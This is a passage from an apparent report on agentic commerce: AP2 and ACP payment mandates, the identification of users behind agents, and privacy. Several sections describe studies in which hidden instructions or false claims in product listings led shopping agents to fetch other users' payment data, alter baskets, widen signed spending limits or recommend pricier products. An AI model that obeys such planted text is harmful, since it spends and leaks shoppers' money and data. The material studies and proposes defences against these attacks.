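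Payment protocols can limit spending, often with a payment token that stands in for card details and works only within set limits. They can also record consent in a signed mandate. Neither the token nor the mandate covers everything Ana wanted from her shoes, such as a good fit and fair value.

### Payment tokens

If Ana gave the agent her card number, anyone who got hold of it could spend up to her card's limit at any shop. A payment token replaces the number, and its issuer enforces the token's restrictions when a shop tries to charge it.

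The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, uses such tokens. It was the basis of Instant Checkout, a feature launched in September 2025 that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Powered by Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the user confirms every step and the shop receives an encrypted token that works only for a specific merchant and amount. The shop still handles delivery, returns and customer support.

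Suppose Ana confirms an order for $112, and the payment company issues a token that works only at shoes.example, for up to $112, within the next half hour. The payment company will refuse the charge if the shop asks for $126, or if a thief tries the token at another shop or after the half hour. These limits hold whatever went wrong with the agent, so they help against hidden text on a page as well as theft. But like a spending cap in an OAuth token, they don't restrict what is in the basket, so the token could still pay for the unwanted $40 gift card.

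Mastercard's Agent Pay also relies on tokens. Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of consumers' chosen cards, so that people keep their payment preferences and rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). That protects Ana's card number and her choice of card, but a token limits the amount, shop or time of a purchase only if the network attaches those conditions to it and checks them at each payment. The networks also have a commercial reason to supply the tokens. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that, as agents move from recommending products to buying them, control of the transaction matters more than control of the interface.

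### What shoppers can use in late 2026

OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout. Josef (2026), in *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift*, a post for the payments company Checkout.com, describes how ChatGPT now helps people find products while shops run their own checkouts. ACP expanded to cover product discovery as well as payment. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* still counts ACP and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) as the two leading protocols, mainly because so many people use ChatGPT and Gemini. The report describes consumers' interest in letting agents buy things as lukewarm but growing.

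On 13 November 2026, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Cardholders keep their rewards and, in eligible disputes, their existing protections. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but that the wallet was open at launch only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, who must authorise each purchase.

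Mastercard is preparing for purchases with less human involvement. In October 2026 it demonstrated a service for agents that pay one another (Mastercard, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?*, 2026). The company's head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point" for this kind of commerce (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026).

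If Ana approves each purchase, as she must with ChatGPT Wallet, her consent is recent and covers one order. If she wants the agent to buy the shoes while she sleeps, she has to consent in advance, and the shop and the bank need a way to check what she agreed to. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to cover both cases.

### The parties in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. AP2's first version had three documents, called the Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate, which tells the shop what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate for the companies that move the money. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, five parties have defined jobs:

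- The shopping agent fills the basket and drafts the mandates.
- The merchant, here shoes.example, signs a record of the order and checks the Checkout Mandate.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, has access to Ana's payment methods and issues a token after checking the Payment Mandate.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment and checks that the token belongs to this order.
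- The trusted surface is a screen that shows Ana the draft mandates and obtains her consent.

One company can do several of these jobs. For example, Ana's operator could supply both the shopping agent and the trusted surface. The trusted surface must not use a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. All mandate checks must also run in ordinary, predictable code.

### Ana approves the order herself

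AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out a purchase with the user present. With Ana's shoes, it would go like this:

1. Ana asks for running shoes, and her agent fills a basket at the shop.
2. The shop creates a checkout, which lists the items and the total, and signs it.
3. The agent chooses one of the payment methods that the credential provider offers.
4. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both include the same hash of the signed checkout, so neither will work with a different order.
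5. The trusted surface shows Ana the drafts and asks her to confirm, perhaps with a fingerprint. It then signs both mandates with her key.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
8. The payment processor checks that the token matches the checkout.
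9. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

If delivery had raised the price to $126, Ana would have seen that total in step 5 and could have refused. After she signs, the shop cannot raise the price without changing the checkout, which would make the hashes differ.

To protect the user's privacy, AP2 gives the shop the list of items but gives the credential provider only the amount, the payee and the payment method. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the user is present. AP2 therefore adds the most when the user is away.

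### The agent buys while Ana is away

Ana can instead sign "open" mandates, which contain conditions rather than a finished order. The trusted surface shows her the conditions and signs with her key, and she leaves. Hers might look like this:

| Condition | Ana's value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | One pair, from a list of acceptable product codes | Shop |
| Allowed merchants | shoes.example | Shop |
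| Amount | At most $120 | Credential provider and card network |
| Allowed payees | shoes.example | Credential provider and card network |
| Linked order | A hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Payment processor |
| Expiry | 18:00 | Each party that checks a mandate |

When the agent finds a suitable pair, the shop signs a checkout as before. The agent then writes "closed" mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed versions together, and each recipient checks that the order meets the conditions. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so someone who steals them cannot use them without the agent's private key.

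These conditions would have prevented two of Ana's earlier problems. The amount condition applies to the whole payment, including delivery, so the credential provider would refuse to issue a token for $126. The items condition requires the basket to match the list exactly, so the shop would have to reject the gift card even if the total stayed below $120.

However, only the shop sees the items, and it profits from the sale. If the shop skipped the check, the credential provider couldn't catch the mistake because it has no list of the items. An investigator could run the check later from the saved mandate.

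If an order doesn't clearly meet the conditions, the shop or the credential provider can return an error that brings Ana back to approve it herself. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first order failed. A user can also allow repeated purchases, such as one a month, within a total budget.

AP2 states the maximum amount in whole cents, so Ana's $120 limit is written as 12000. But one example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confuses the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

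Version 0.2 of AP2 also doesn't yet cover passing a mandate's authority down a chain of agents. The open mandate names one agent's key. If that key belongs to Ana's main agent, her subagent cannot close the mandates and has to return the order to the main agent for signing.

### Whose key signs for the user

The signature that AP2 attributes to the user may not come from a key the user controls. In one arrangement, Ana has her own credential, for example on her phone. In another, which AP2 calls the trusted agent provider model, the company providing the agent signs with its own key after Ana consents, and the other parties accept the signature because they have that company on a list. AP2's sample open mandates use a key labeled "agent-provider-key-1". UCP supports AP2 mandates as an extension, and its *AP2 Mandates* also lets a trusted platform publish the key for this purpose.

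If Ana signs with her own credential, the operator cannot fabricate her consent unless it controls her device or the software on it. Under the provider model, the mandate shows only that the operator vouches for her consent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the same limitation, because the operator signs the statement that its agent is acting for the customer. A bank in a dispute would want to know which model the parties used, because the operator may itself be a party to the dispute.

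### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for logging in and proving identity, and released version 0.2 the same day. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what a user has authorised. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* reports that Google and Mastercard had worked on the framework together so that purchases made in the user's absence would remain accountable. People can examine the record after a purchase as proof of what the user authorised, which helps to settle disputes but cannot prevent a bad purchase.

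The FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on authentication for agents. Its payments group will review and develop the standards contributed by Google and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) identifies the underlying problem as authorisation models that assume a person acts directly. Contributing AP2 to FIDO gives companies other than Google a say in the protocol, though PaymentsJournal points out that it also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

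AP2 has had little testing in real shops. When Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues studied version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own. The published sample agents use simulated payment services. The AP2 studies below therefore cover only sample code and laboratory systems, and cannot show how often real shoppers lose money.

### A worse pair at $119

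Suppose shoes.example sells a good pair for $75, and another supplier lists a worse pair for $119, including delivery. The second supplier falsely claims in its product description that the maker has discontinued the cheaper shoe and replaced it with the expensive one. Ana's agent reads this and treats the claim as true.

If Ana is present, the trusted surface shows her the $119 pair. The agent tells her that the cheaper pair is no longer available, and she approves. Her signature is genuine, and she has seen the correct product and price, but she based her decision on a false statement.

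If Ana is away, she has already signed a list of acceptable products. Because the list uses product codes, the agent has to consult the catalogue before it drafts the list, and it may have read the false statement then. The $119 pair is on the list and the $75 pair is not. Every later check succeeds:

- The shop finds an approved product code, its own name among the allowed merchants and an unaltered checkout.
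- The credential provider finds an amount below $120 and the right payee.
- The payment processor finds a token that matches the order.

The valid mandates show that someone with an accepted key approved these conditions or this order. To conclude that Ana wanted the shoes, the bank would also have to assume that the agent gave her accurate information and turned her wishes into the right conditions, neither of which AP2's signatures prove.

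### How easily product text changes the agent's choice

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published the first experiments on this weakness in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, with four agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it each time to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran it 10 times normally, 10 times with instructions hidden in a product description, and 10 times with a dishonest user who tried to get other customers' data.

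The signatures remained valid throughout the tests. The agent ranked the doctored product first in all 10 runs with hidden instructions and in none of the normal runs. In six of the 10, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the effect of the attack was harder to isolate. The dishonest user obtained another customer's data in two runs, and in three more the system made a partial attempt to fetch it.

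Thirty runs with one request and one model show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how common it would be. A product ranked first also may not be bought. In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman followed the attacks further in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They tested the sample agent for purchases with the user present, using the AP2 version 0.2 code unchanged, although they call the mandates by their older names. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controls the product descriptions.

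| What the merchant's text corrupted | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card lookup: the agent fetched another user's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The basket: for example, an added item or a changed price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The choice: the agent recommended a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The attacks on the card lookup and the basket used instructions whose wording the researchers improved over three rounds. The success rate rose from 32 to 60 to 90 percent against the card lookup and from 14 to 34 to 56 percent against the basket. These figures therefore reflect an attacker who keeps improving the wording, not a typical dishonest listing.

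The attack on the choice of product resembles Ana's case. The text contained no instruction, only a false claim about stock or about which product had replaced another. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a web page, but a shopping agent has to use the facts in product listings. Across 17 Google models, the attack's success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and the newer Flash-Lite model was misled much more often than the older one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was misled by 41.1 percent of the claims and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by only 1.2 percent. Claude Opus 5 often checked with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

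This result suggests that developers can train models to resist such claims. But AP2 cannot require a resistant model, and Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor general ability reliably predicted resistance. The rates also apply only to the model versions tested, and later versions could do better or worse.

The researchers found the same weakness outside AP2, in Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted their strongest false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight attempts. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 attempts. The page without the claim never changed the recommendation. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and shopping agents normally get product information from pages they fetch.

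None of these tests involved real shoppers. The 73.3 percent is how often the agent recommended the wrong product, and some people would notice the higher price or look for the cheaper shoe themselves. A user who is away can't do either, but Louck and colleagues did not test the sample agent live in that case.

### When the attack changes the limit

A spending limit is useful only if it is the one the user intended. Aviv and colleagues show how a merchant could tamper with it before the user signs. In their example, a user wants one camera for no more than $50. Part of the shopping system should flag any difference between the draft mandates and the request, but a change to its instructions has made it too lenient. The merchant writes in its terms that the purchase may need a larger budget, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies this range,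 with no payee, into the open mandates.

The trusted surface shows the user that the maximum is $80 and that payees are unrestricted, with an explanation that the checkout may need these terms. The user trusts the system, sees no warning and approves. The merchant later charges $80, and the payment passes every check because $80 is now the signed limit.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface compare the maximum with the user's original request and reject a higher figure unless the user has explicitly approved it. This check would work for a plain number such as Ana's $120, but it would be harder to apply to a request for "decent shoes at a sensible price."

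The camera example is one of five demonstrations in a much broader study. The researchers divided an AP2 purchase into five phases and considered five ways of setting up the system, such as one with a marketplace in the middle or one in which both sides share the same tools. They catalogued 48 threats in five families:

| What the attacker corrupts | Threats |
|---|---|
| The meaning of a mandate, as in the camera example | 10 |
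| The identity of the party that authorised something | 9 |
| The software, models and directories that the system relies on | 13 |
| The link between what the user approved and what the system carries out | 9 |
| The records needed after a purchase | 7 |

They rated eight of the 48 as High in at least one set-up, and their five demonstrations cover all eight. The rating is the average of a standard severity score and a score for features typical of AI agents, each out of 10, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks had worked only in demonstrations. For false information that reaches the agent before signing, this gives:

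(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

The High band begins at 7.0. The formula gives higher ratings to threats that exploit what is distinctive about agents. Reusing an old mandate has a higher standard severity score, 8.9, but rates only 6.3 in a system with a single agent on each side, because the attack depends little on the agent's reasoning. The ratings assume no extra defences. They help developers decide what to fix first, but do not estimate how often an attack will happen.

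### A defence that checks the basket

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which mostly leaves the merchant's text alone and checks what the agent does after reading it. It has three main parts:

- **Card lookup.** The agent can no longer name the customer whose payment methods it wants. The system identifies the customer from the login session and issues a token that works once, for one basket and one merchant.
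- **Basket.** Software saves the products and prices that the shop displayed and compares them with the signed basket. It rejects an extra item, a changed price, a wrong total or a different payee.
- **Choice.** If the user set no budget and the agent picked something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request, the system asks the user to confirm.

In the tests, the checks on the card lookup and the basket stopped the attacks they were meant to stop and rejected no legitimate purchases. They are simple comparisons, so rewording the product description doesn't help an attacker get past them. A separate text scanner, intended as a backup, did worse. It wrongly flagged 12 percent of harmless cases in a stress test, and attackers who could see its verdicts reworded 79 percent of the basket-altering instructions so that they passed.

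The basket checks accepted all 68 baskets in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, correctly, since each contained a real product at its displayed price. The confirmation rule caught all 68 because the dishonest merchant always promoted a more expensive product. In 24 harmless cases where the more expensive product was the right one, the system asked for confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the eight with one.

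Ana, however, has set a budget. A-VIP treats her $120 as permission to spend up to that amount, so it would not ask her about the $119 pair. Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget to avoid needless questions without weakening the protection. The protection still holds for purchases above the budget, but a dishonest merchant can avoid the question by pricing just below it. The budget also doesn't protect Ana from a bad product that costs no more than the best one. She could ask to confirm every purchase, but she would have to supervise the agent and would still depend on what it told her.

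AP2's conditions have similar strengths and gaps. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, but the one for purchases made in the user's absence fills in the payees and the amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two conditions to the results of attacks on 27 models. The list of payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a maximum equal to the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither condition stopped any of the 597 added items, because the total had not changed. AP2's condition on items should catch these, but the test did not include it. A tight maximum also stopped all 567 cases in which the agent chose a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through, and Ana's $120 is generous when the right pair costs $75.

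### The designers' reply: limits and evidence

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it lists the case where an injected instruction makes the agent pick a bad product. AP2 relies on the conditions in the mandate to limit the damage. In Ana's case, they limit her loss to $120 on one pair of shoes from one shop.

Their other answer is that mandates provide evidence. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a card network deciding a dispute can compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint. Under the specification, the investigator verifies both mandates again, recalculates the checkout hash and checks that the receipts match. The mandates can then serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw.

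This aim is reasonable and answers part of the criticism. If Ana signed for $120 and complains about a $126 charge, the records show that she is right. If she denies approving an order that she signed with her own credential, the records are strong evidence against her. Without them, the bank would have to compare her memory with the operator's own records.

But the designers sometimes claim more. The same FAQ says the principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" addresses the risk that an agent will make an incorrect purchase. The experiments do not support this if "incorrect" means different from what the user wanted. A signed mandate is good evidence that Ana approved certain terms, but somebody still has to infer why she approved them and whether she would have chosen the $75 pair.

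In a dispute over the $119 shoes, the mandates could count against Ana. They show that her agent bought a permitted product from a permitted shop at a permitted price, but they may not include the false statement that led to the choice. AP2's sample checkout includes the product's title and price, the total, and the shipping and return policies, but not the description that the agent read. To show that the listing misled her agent, Ana would need a copy of it from the time of the purchase, and AP2 does not require anyone to keep one.

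## The person behind the agent: identification and privacy

Ana's mandate can show the shop that somebody with an accepted key approved an order of up to $120, without revealing who she is. The shop will learn her address because it has to send her the shoes, but a site that only shows her a page doesn't need her name or address. Some sites only need to know that there is a user whom somebody can hold to account.

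How much a site needs to know about the person behind an agent depends on what the site wants to do. To limit how many pages each visitor fetches, a shop only has to tell when one visitor has made too many requests. To keep out a customer who has returned worn shoes five times, it has to recognise him when he comes back. It needs his legal name only to sue him. Flanagan gives four reasons for identifying agents: settling liability, serving agents more efficiently, security, and the commercial interests of businesses that lose out when an agent buys without seeing an ad. She argues that each calls for different information and that some may not require identifying the agent. A site can also check that an agent has authority to act without learning who gave it that authority.

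### Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle

In its post of 5 November 2026, Cloudflare sided with sites that can no longer see who their users are. Its main rule, the Intermediation Principle, is that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Rijo explains that a site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, as if the user had visited directly. The site should also be able to recognise and hold accountable the agent and its operator, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once, which no person could.

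The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies. A scale suits the problem better than a choice between named and anonymous users because sites' needs vary so much. The main proposals concern agents that run on computers other than the user's. Cloudflare treats agents on the user's own machine, such as OpenClaw, separately.

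When Ana visits the shop herself, it sees a network address, a browser and perhaps a cookie from her last visit, which she can delete. Read literally, the principle upholds that relationship, so it would not entitle the shop to her name or to an identifier she can't delete. But an identifier from her operator could easily outlast a cookie, and the shop would then know more about Ana when she uses an agent than when she doesn't.

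### One account behind a shared agent

A site that blocks a whole agent platform to stop one attacker, Cloudflare points out, can shut out honest users who just want to order pizza. Cloudflare presented new controls for such agents in Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), a day before it published the principle. By Rijo's account, its customers can now act against one abusive account and keep serving everyone else who uses the same agent. They do this with the Hashed User ID, which works like this at Ana's shop:

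1. Ana's agent logs in with her username.
2. Cloudflare, which screens the shop's traffic, recognises the login and turns the username into a code. The same username always produces the same code at this shop but a different one at other sites.
3. The shop's traffic reports show the code together with the account's activity, including its locations and browsers.
4. If the account misbehaves, the shop can block requests that carry its code.

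Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself for this service, according to Lee in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*. The shop already knows the usernames because it runs the accounts, so the code does little to hide Ana from the shop. The code mainly stops different sites from matching their records. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes the feature as optional and available only to enterprise customers of its bot management product, who must request access. A small shoe shop would probably have to do without it.

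Lee favors acting on accounts because attackers can switch IP addresses effortlessly but have to work to create credible new accounts. That is true only where the site makes accounts hard to open. The method also needs a login, so it can't help if an agent checks out as a guest.

Lee's example of a suspicious account is one used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. Ana's account could look the same if she browsed at home while her agent and subagent ran on servers in two other cities. A shop that blocked every such account would block some people just for using agents.

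### One pseudonym per site, or one for every site

The Hashed User ID is a pseudonym, a stable label that stands in for a name. Ana's operator could also create pseudonyms and send them with her agent's requests. Suppose it computes them from her account number with a secret key and a hash function H:

- for one site: H(secret key, Ana's account number, shoes.example)
- for every site: H(secret key, Ana's account number)

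The first formula includes the site's name, so the shoe shop and a pharmacy receive different codes and cannot tell from them that they share a customer. The second produces the same code everywhere. What a site can do to Ana, and what it can learn about her, depends on which kind of information it receives:

| What the site receives | What it can do | What sites can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the operator's signature | Block the whole operator | One of the operator's customers visited |
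| An anonymous proof of membership | Refuse her once she reaches a limit | A member of some approved group visited |
| A pseudonym for this site | Ban her here | Her history here |
| A pseudonym shared by all sites | Ban her here and warn other sites | Her history everywhere, if they compare records |
| Her legal name | Sue her | Her history everywhere, plus whatever else they can find under her name |

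Flanagan worries most that services will be able to connect what a person's agents do in different places. Tracking companies already do this with browsing, but agents can reveal more because they also carry a person's goals and limits. She compares knowing that someone visited several airline sites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody in that transaction needs all of this information, but if the airline, a clinic and a job board all received the same pseudonym, a data broker could combine it. Meunier and Major warn of the same danger from signing keys tied to a person, and Hardt addresses it by using a different pseudonym at each site.

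Using a separate pseudonym for each site may not stop sites from linking their records of the same person. If Ana gives the shoe shop and the pharmacy the same email and delivery address, they can match those instead. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that even with anonymous tokens, sites may connect visits through IP addresses, cookies, accounts or timing.

### Proving membership without a name

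Rescorla and Barnes's July 2026 proposal, Anonymous Bot Authentication, removes the pseudonym as well. It uses anonymous credentials, which prove that the holder belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. In the draft, the members are bots, and the site learns neither which bot is visiting nor who operates it. The scheme would protect Ana, rather than her operator, only if each user's agent counted as a separate member. Rescorla and Barnes note that the same cryptography can serve individual users.

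Two organisations take part besides the agent and the site. An anchor decides who may join the group, under a policy that it can publish. For example, it might admit any registered company, or anyone who pays $100. A moderator, which the site can run itself, issues the credentials and enforces the limits. A first visit to the shoe shop would go like this:

1. The anchor checks Ana's agent against its policy and gives it an endorsement, a signed statement that it has passed. The agent can use this endorsement at any number of sites.
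2. The agent proves to the shop's moderator that it has an endorsement from this anchor, without showing the endorsement.
3. If the shop accepts the anchor, the moderator gives the agent a credential that is good for a fixed number of uses, say 1,000 requests.
4. The agent presents the credential with its later requests. The moderator can tell that it is valid and within its limit, but not which agent is using it or which earlier requests came from the same agent.

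The second step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The agent checks the anchor's signature on its own computer and produces a proof that the check succeeded. The moderator can verify this proof but cannot work back from it to the endorsement. If the agent showed the endorsement itself, the moderator could recognise it next time. Such proofs take far more computing power and data than the credential does, so the agent makes one at the start and then uses the credential for each request.

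The agent could still cheat by repeating the second step to collect more credentials. To prevent this, each proof includes a code called a nullifier, which depends on the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current period, such as a day. If the agent asks the same moderator twice in one day, the moderator sees the same code and refuses the second request. The code changes the next day and is different at every other site, so it is in effect a temporary pseudonym for a single site. It appears only when the agent asks for a credential.

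The moderator chooses the limit and can set a higher one for an anchor that serves busy crawlers. But it must treat everyone with the same anchor alike, because it can't tell them apart.

Rescorla and Barnes list what a site can and cannot do with their system:

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| Limiting the requests of a single bot | Lists of individual bots to admit or refuse |
| Giving bots different content from people | Auditing what a bot has done |
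| Admitting only bots that meet set criteria or take part in a scheme, such as paying for access | Authenticating the site's own services |
| Telling bots from people | |
| Recognising approved bots that change or share IP addresses | |
| Keeping a client's requests unlinkable | |

The omissions are deliberate, because Rescorla and Barnes want to keep sites from singling out particular bots. A site could get closer to a list of approved bots by accepting only anchors with very narrow policies, but each anchor would then have fewer members, making them easier to recognise, and an anchor with one member would identify that member completely.

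The draft also lists several weaknesses. Two agents that use different sites can lend each other their endorsements and so double their allowances. A bot can collect many endorsements if anchors give them out too easily. Some patterns of abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on one account after another, become harder to notice. A site that acts as its own anchor could secretly use a different key for each user, which would reveal who was visiting. The draft has not yet had significant security analysis. It also reports a possible flaw in the underlying protocol, whose nullifier doesn't seem to include the moderator's identity. This might prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

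Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT, a protocol that would verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. An older system, Privacy Pass, already lets a browser prove anonymously that it has passed some check, and Cloudflare handles billions of its tokens a day. But if someone receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after using a few, nobody can cancel the rest.

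Cloudflare supports both anonymous proofs and tools for acting against individual accounts. In April it wrote that companies making millions of requests can reasonably identify themselves, while people and the AI assistants acting for them need anonymity. This position is hard to reconcile with its November principle that sites must be able to hold those assistants' users to account.

### Why sanctions and tracking go together

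The conflict comes from a short argument:

1. To punish a person for what their agent did, someone must connect the act to that person's later visits, in order to ban them, or to their name, in order to sue them.
2. Whoever can make this connection for harmful acts can also make it for harmless ones, because nobody knows in advance which acts will turn out to be harmful.
3. Any system that allows sanctions on a person therefore also allows someone to track that person.

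Cloudflare makes a similar point about limiting requests. It says a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but at most two of these at once. The company knows of no widely used system in which the same party is both anonymous and accountable.

The second premise is too strong. From a nullifier, the moderator learns only that an agent has already asked for a credential today, not how the agent used it. Another design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, lets a visitor prove "I have a good history with this service" without revealing who they are. Sites can therefore ration access, and to some extent reward good behaviour, without keeping a history of each person. But this works best for conduct that a site can judge at once. If the shop learns in March that someone used a stolen card in January, it can't use an anonymous credential to find the agent that placed the order. The argument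 therefore still applies to fraud and disputed purchases, which are often discovered late.

The argument also leaves open who must be able to track the person, and how widely. A shop can ban someone as long as it can recognise them when they come back, and a lawsuit requires only that a court can get their name once. The two main compromises are each meant to allow only that much.

### What the compromises cost

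If a customer has a different pseudonym at each site, he can be banned from one shop and go to another, which has to discover the problem for itself. If the pseudonym is derived from a username, as the Hashed User ID is, he can also open a new account at the first shop. A pseudonym from the operator is harder to escape, because his agent would carry the same one into the new account. But the shop then has to trust the operator to send the right pseudonym, even though the operator has an incentive to keep a paying customer.

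The other compromise is the licence-plate arrangement from the agent ID proposals, in which the operator keeps the user's name and reveals it only on a legal demand. Ana's operator would have to verify her legal name and keep records of her account and instructions long enough for a court to ask for them. Those records would include the same details Flanagan fears sites could piece together, such as the medical condition and the secret interview. A thief, a dishonest employee or an oppressive government could get them from a single company.

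Legal demands are also slow and expensive. Few shops would go to court over Ana's $126 order. An operator abroad might ignore the demand, and if someone runs OpenClaw at home, there is no operator to ask. This compromise works much better for serious fraud than for small disputes, where a ban at one site is usually enough.

### A ticket scalper among a million users

Suppose a ticket site allows four tickets per person for a concert. A scalper and a million other people use the same agent, and the scalper opens 500 accounts on the site to buy 2,000 tickets.

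If the site sees only the operator's signature, it must either tolerate the scalper or block all of the operator's million users. With Hashed User IDs, it can block each of the scalper's 500 accounts, but it has to find them first, and each has bought only four tickets, as an ordinary customer might. A pseudonym from the operator works better, because all 500 accounts would carry the same code and the site could refuse to sell him a fifth ticket.

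Anonymous credentials could work just as well. The site could require one use of a credential per ticket and allow each agent four uses during the sale. The scalper would have to stop at four tickets, and the site would never learn who he was.

But both methods fail if he can easily get 500 accounts with the operator or 500 endorsements. If an endorsement costs $100, he would have to pay $50,000, or $25 per ticket. That might wipe out his profit on a small concert, but not on one where he makes $200 per ticket. $100 would also be a lot for a fan who wants a single seat. Checking each person's identity before issuing an endorsement would be fairer to fans and harder for him to get around, but the anchor would then know everyone's name.

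In Rescorla and Barnes's design, at least, the anchor can't tell from the cryptography which sites an endorsement's holder visits. If the anchor and the operator were separate companies, the anchor could hold the names and the operator the record of what people's agents did. A court could still combine the two if both companies kept a way to match their customers, but a break-in at either one would reveal much less than if one company held both.

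If the site discovers the scheme only when the tickets appear on a resale page, a pseudonym lets it ban the scalper from the next sale, but an anonymous credential doesn't. The site can still cancel the tickets by number. The operator would probably not provide the scalper's name until after the concert, when it would be useful mainly for a lawsuit.

### A person who needs an agent to use the web

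Flanagan also mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. Suppose Ben is blind and relies on an agent to describe pages and fill in forms. If a shop blocks agents, Ana can visit it herself, but Ben may have no other way to use it.

He also has more to lose from tracking. Ana's agent buys her shoes, but Ben's deals with his bank, his doctor and his job applications, so a pseudonym shared by all sites would let them link records covering much of his life. If one site banned him by mistake and warned the others, they could all refuse him. With a different pseudonym for each site, the mistake would affect him only on the site that made it. Keeping his identity with the operator would hide his name from the sites, but the operator's records would reveal an unusual amount about him.

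Anonymous credentials keep a site from singling Ben out, but they could cause him other problems. If his endorsement came from an anchor that serves only disabled people, every site that saw the anchor's name would learn of his disability. An anchor for the general public would be safer. Rescorla and Barnes also describe a way to hide which of several equivalent anchors issued an endorsement. Ben's agent may have to open more pages than other people's agents, but a site cannot raise his limit without raising it for everyone with the same anchor. If the anchor refuses to endorse him, he could lose access to every site that relies on it.

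Cloudflare warns that once sites can ask for one kind of anonymous proof, they may start asking for others. Sites might admit only devices that a manufacturer vouches for, or people with an Apple or Google account, and exclude users of older or unusual equipment. Cloudflare's proposed test for any such system is that anyone in the world should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. If a system failed this test, people who depend on specialised software, including many disabled people, would be among the first to suffer.

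Doing without such proofs is risky for Ben too. Cloudflare expects that sites unable to control automated traffic will increasingly require an account just to read a page. He would then have to identify himself to read things that people now read anonymously. An anonymous credential seems the better choice for reading, provided he can choose among several anchors. When he buys something, he usually has to open an account or give the shop an address anyway, so a pseudonym that works only at that shop reveals little more about him and lets the shop deal with him as an individual customer.

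## Visibility: how much agent activity can be seen, and by whom

Visibility is an institution's ability to learn that an agent acted, which agent it was, and for whom it acted. The same act can be visible to one institution and hidden from another. When Ana's subagent compares prices at ten shops and buys from one, each shop sees one visit, her bank sees one payment, and only the operator sees all of these acts. Anyone who claims that agents are becoming more visible therefore has to specify who can see them, which of their acts, and in what detail.

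### What developers disclose

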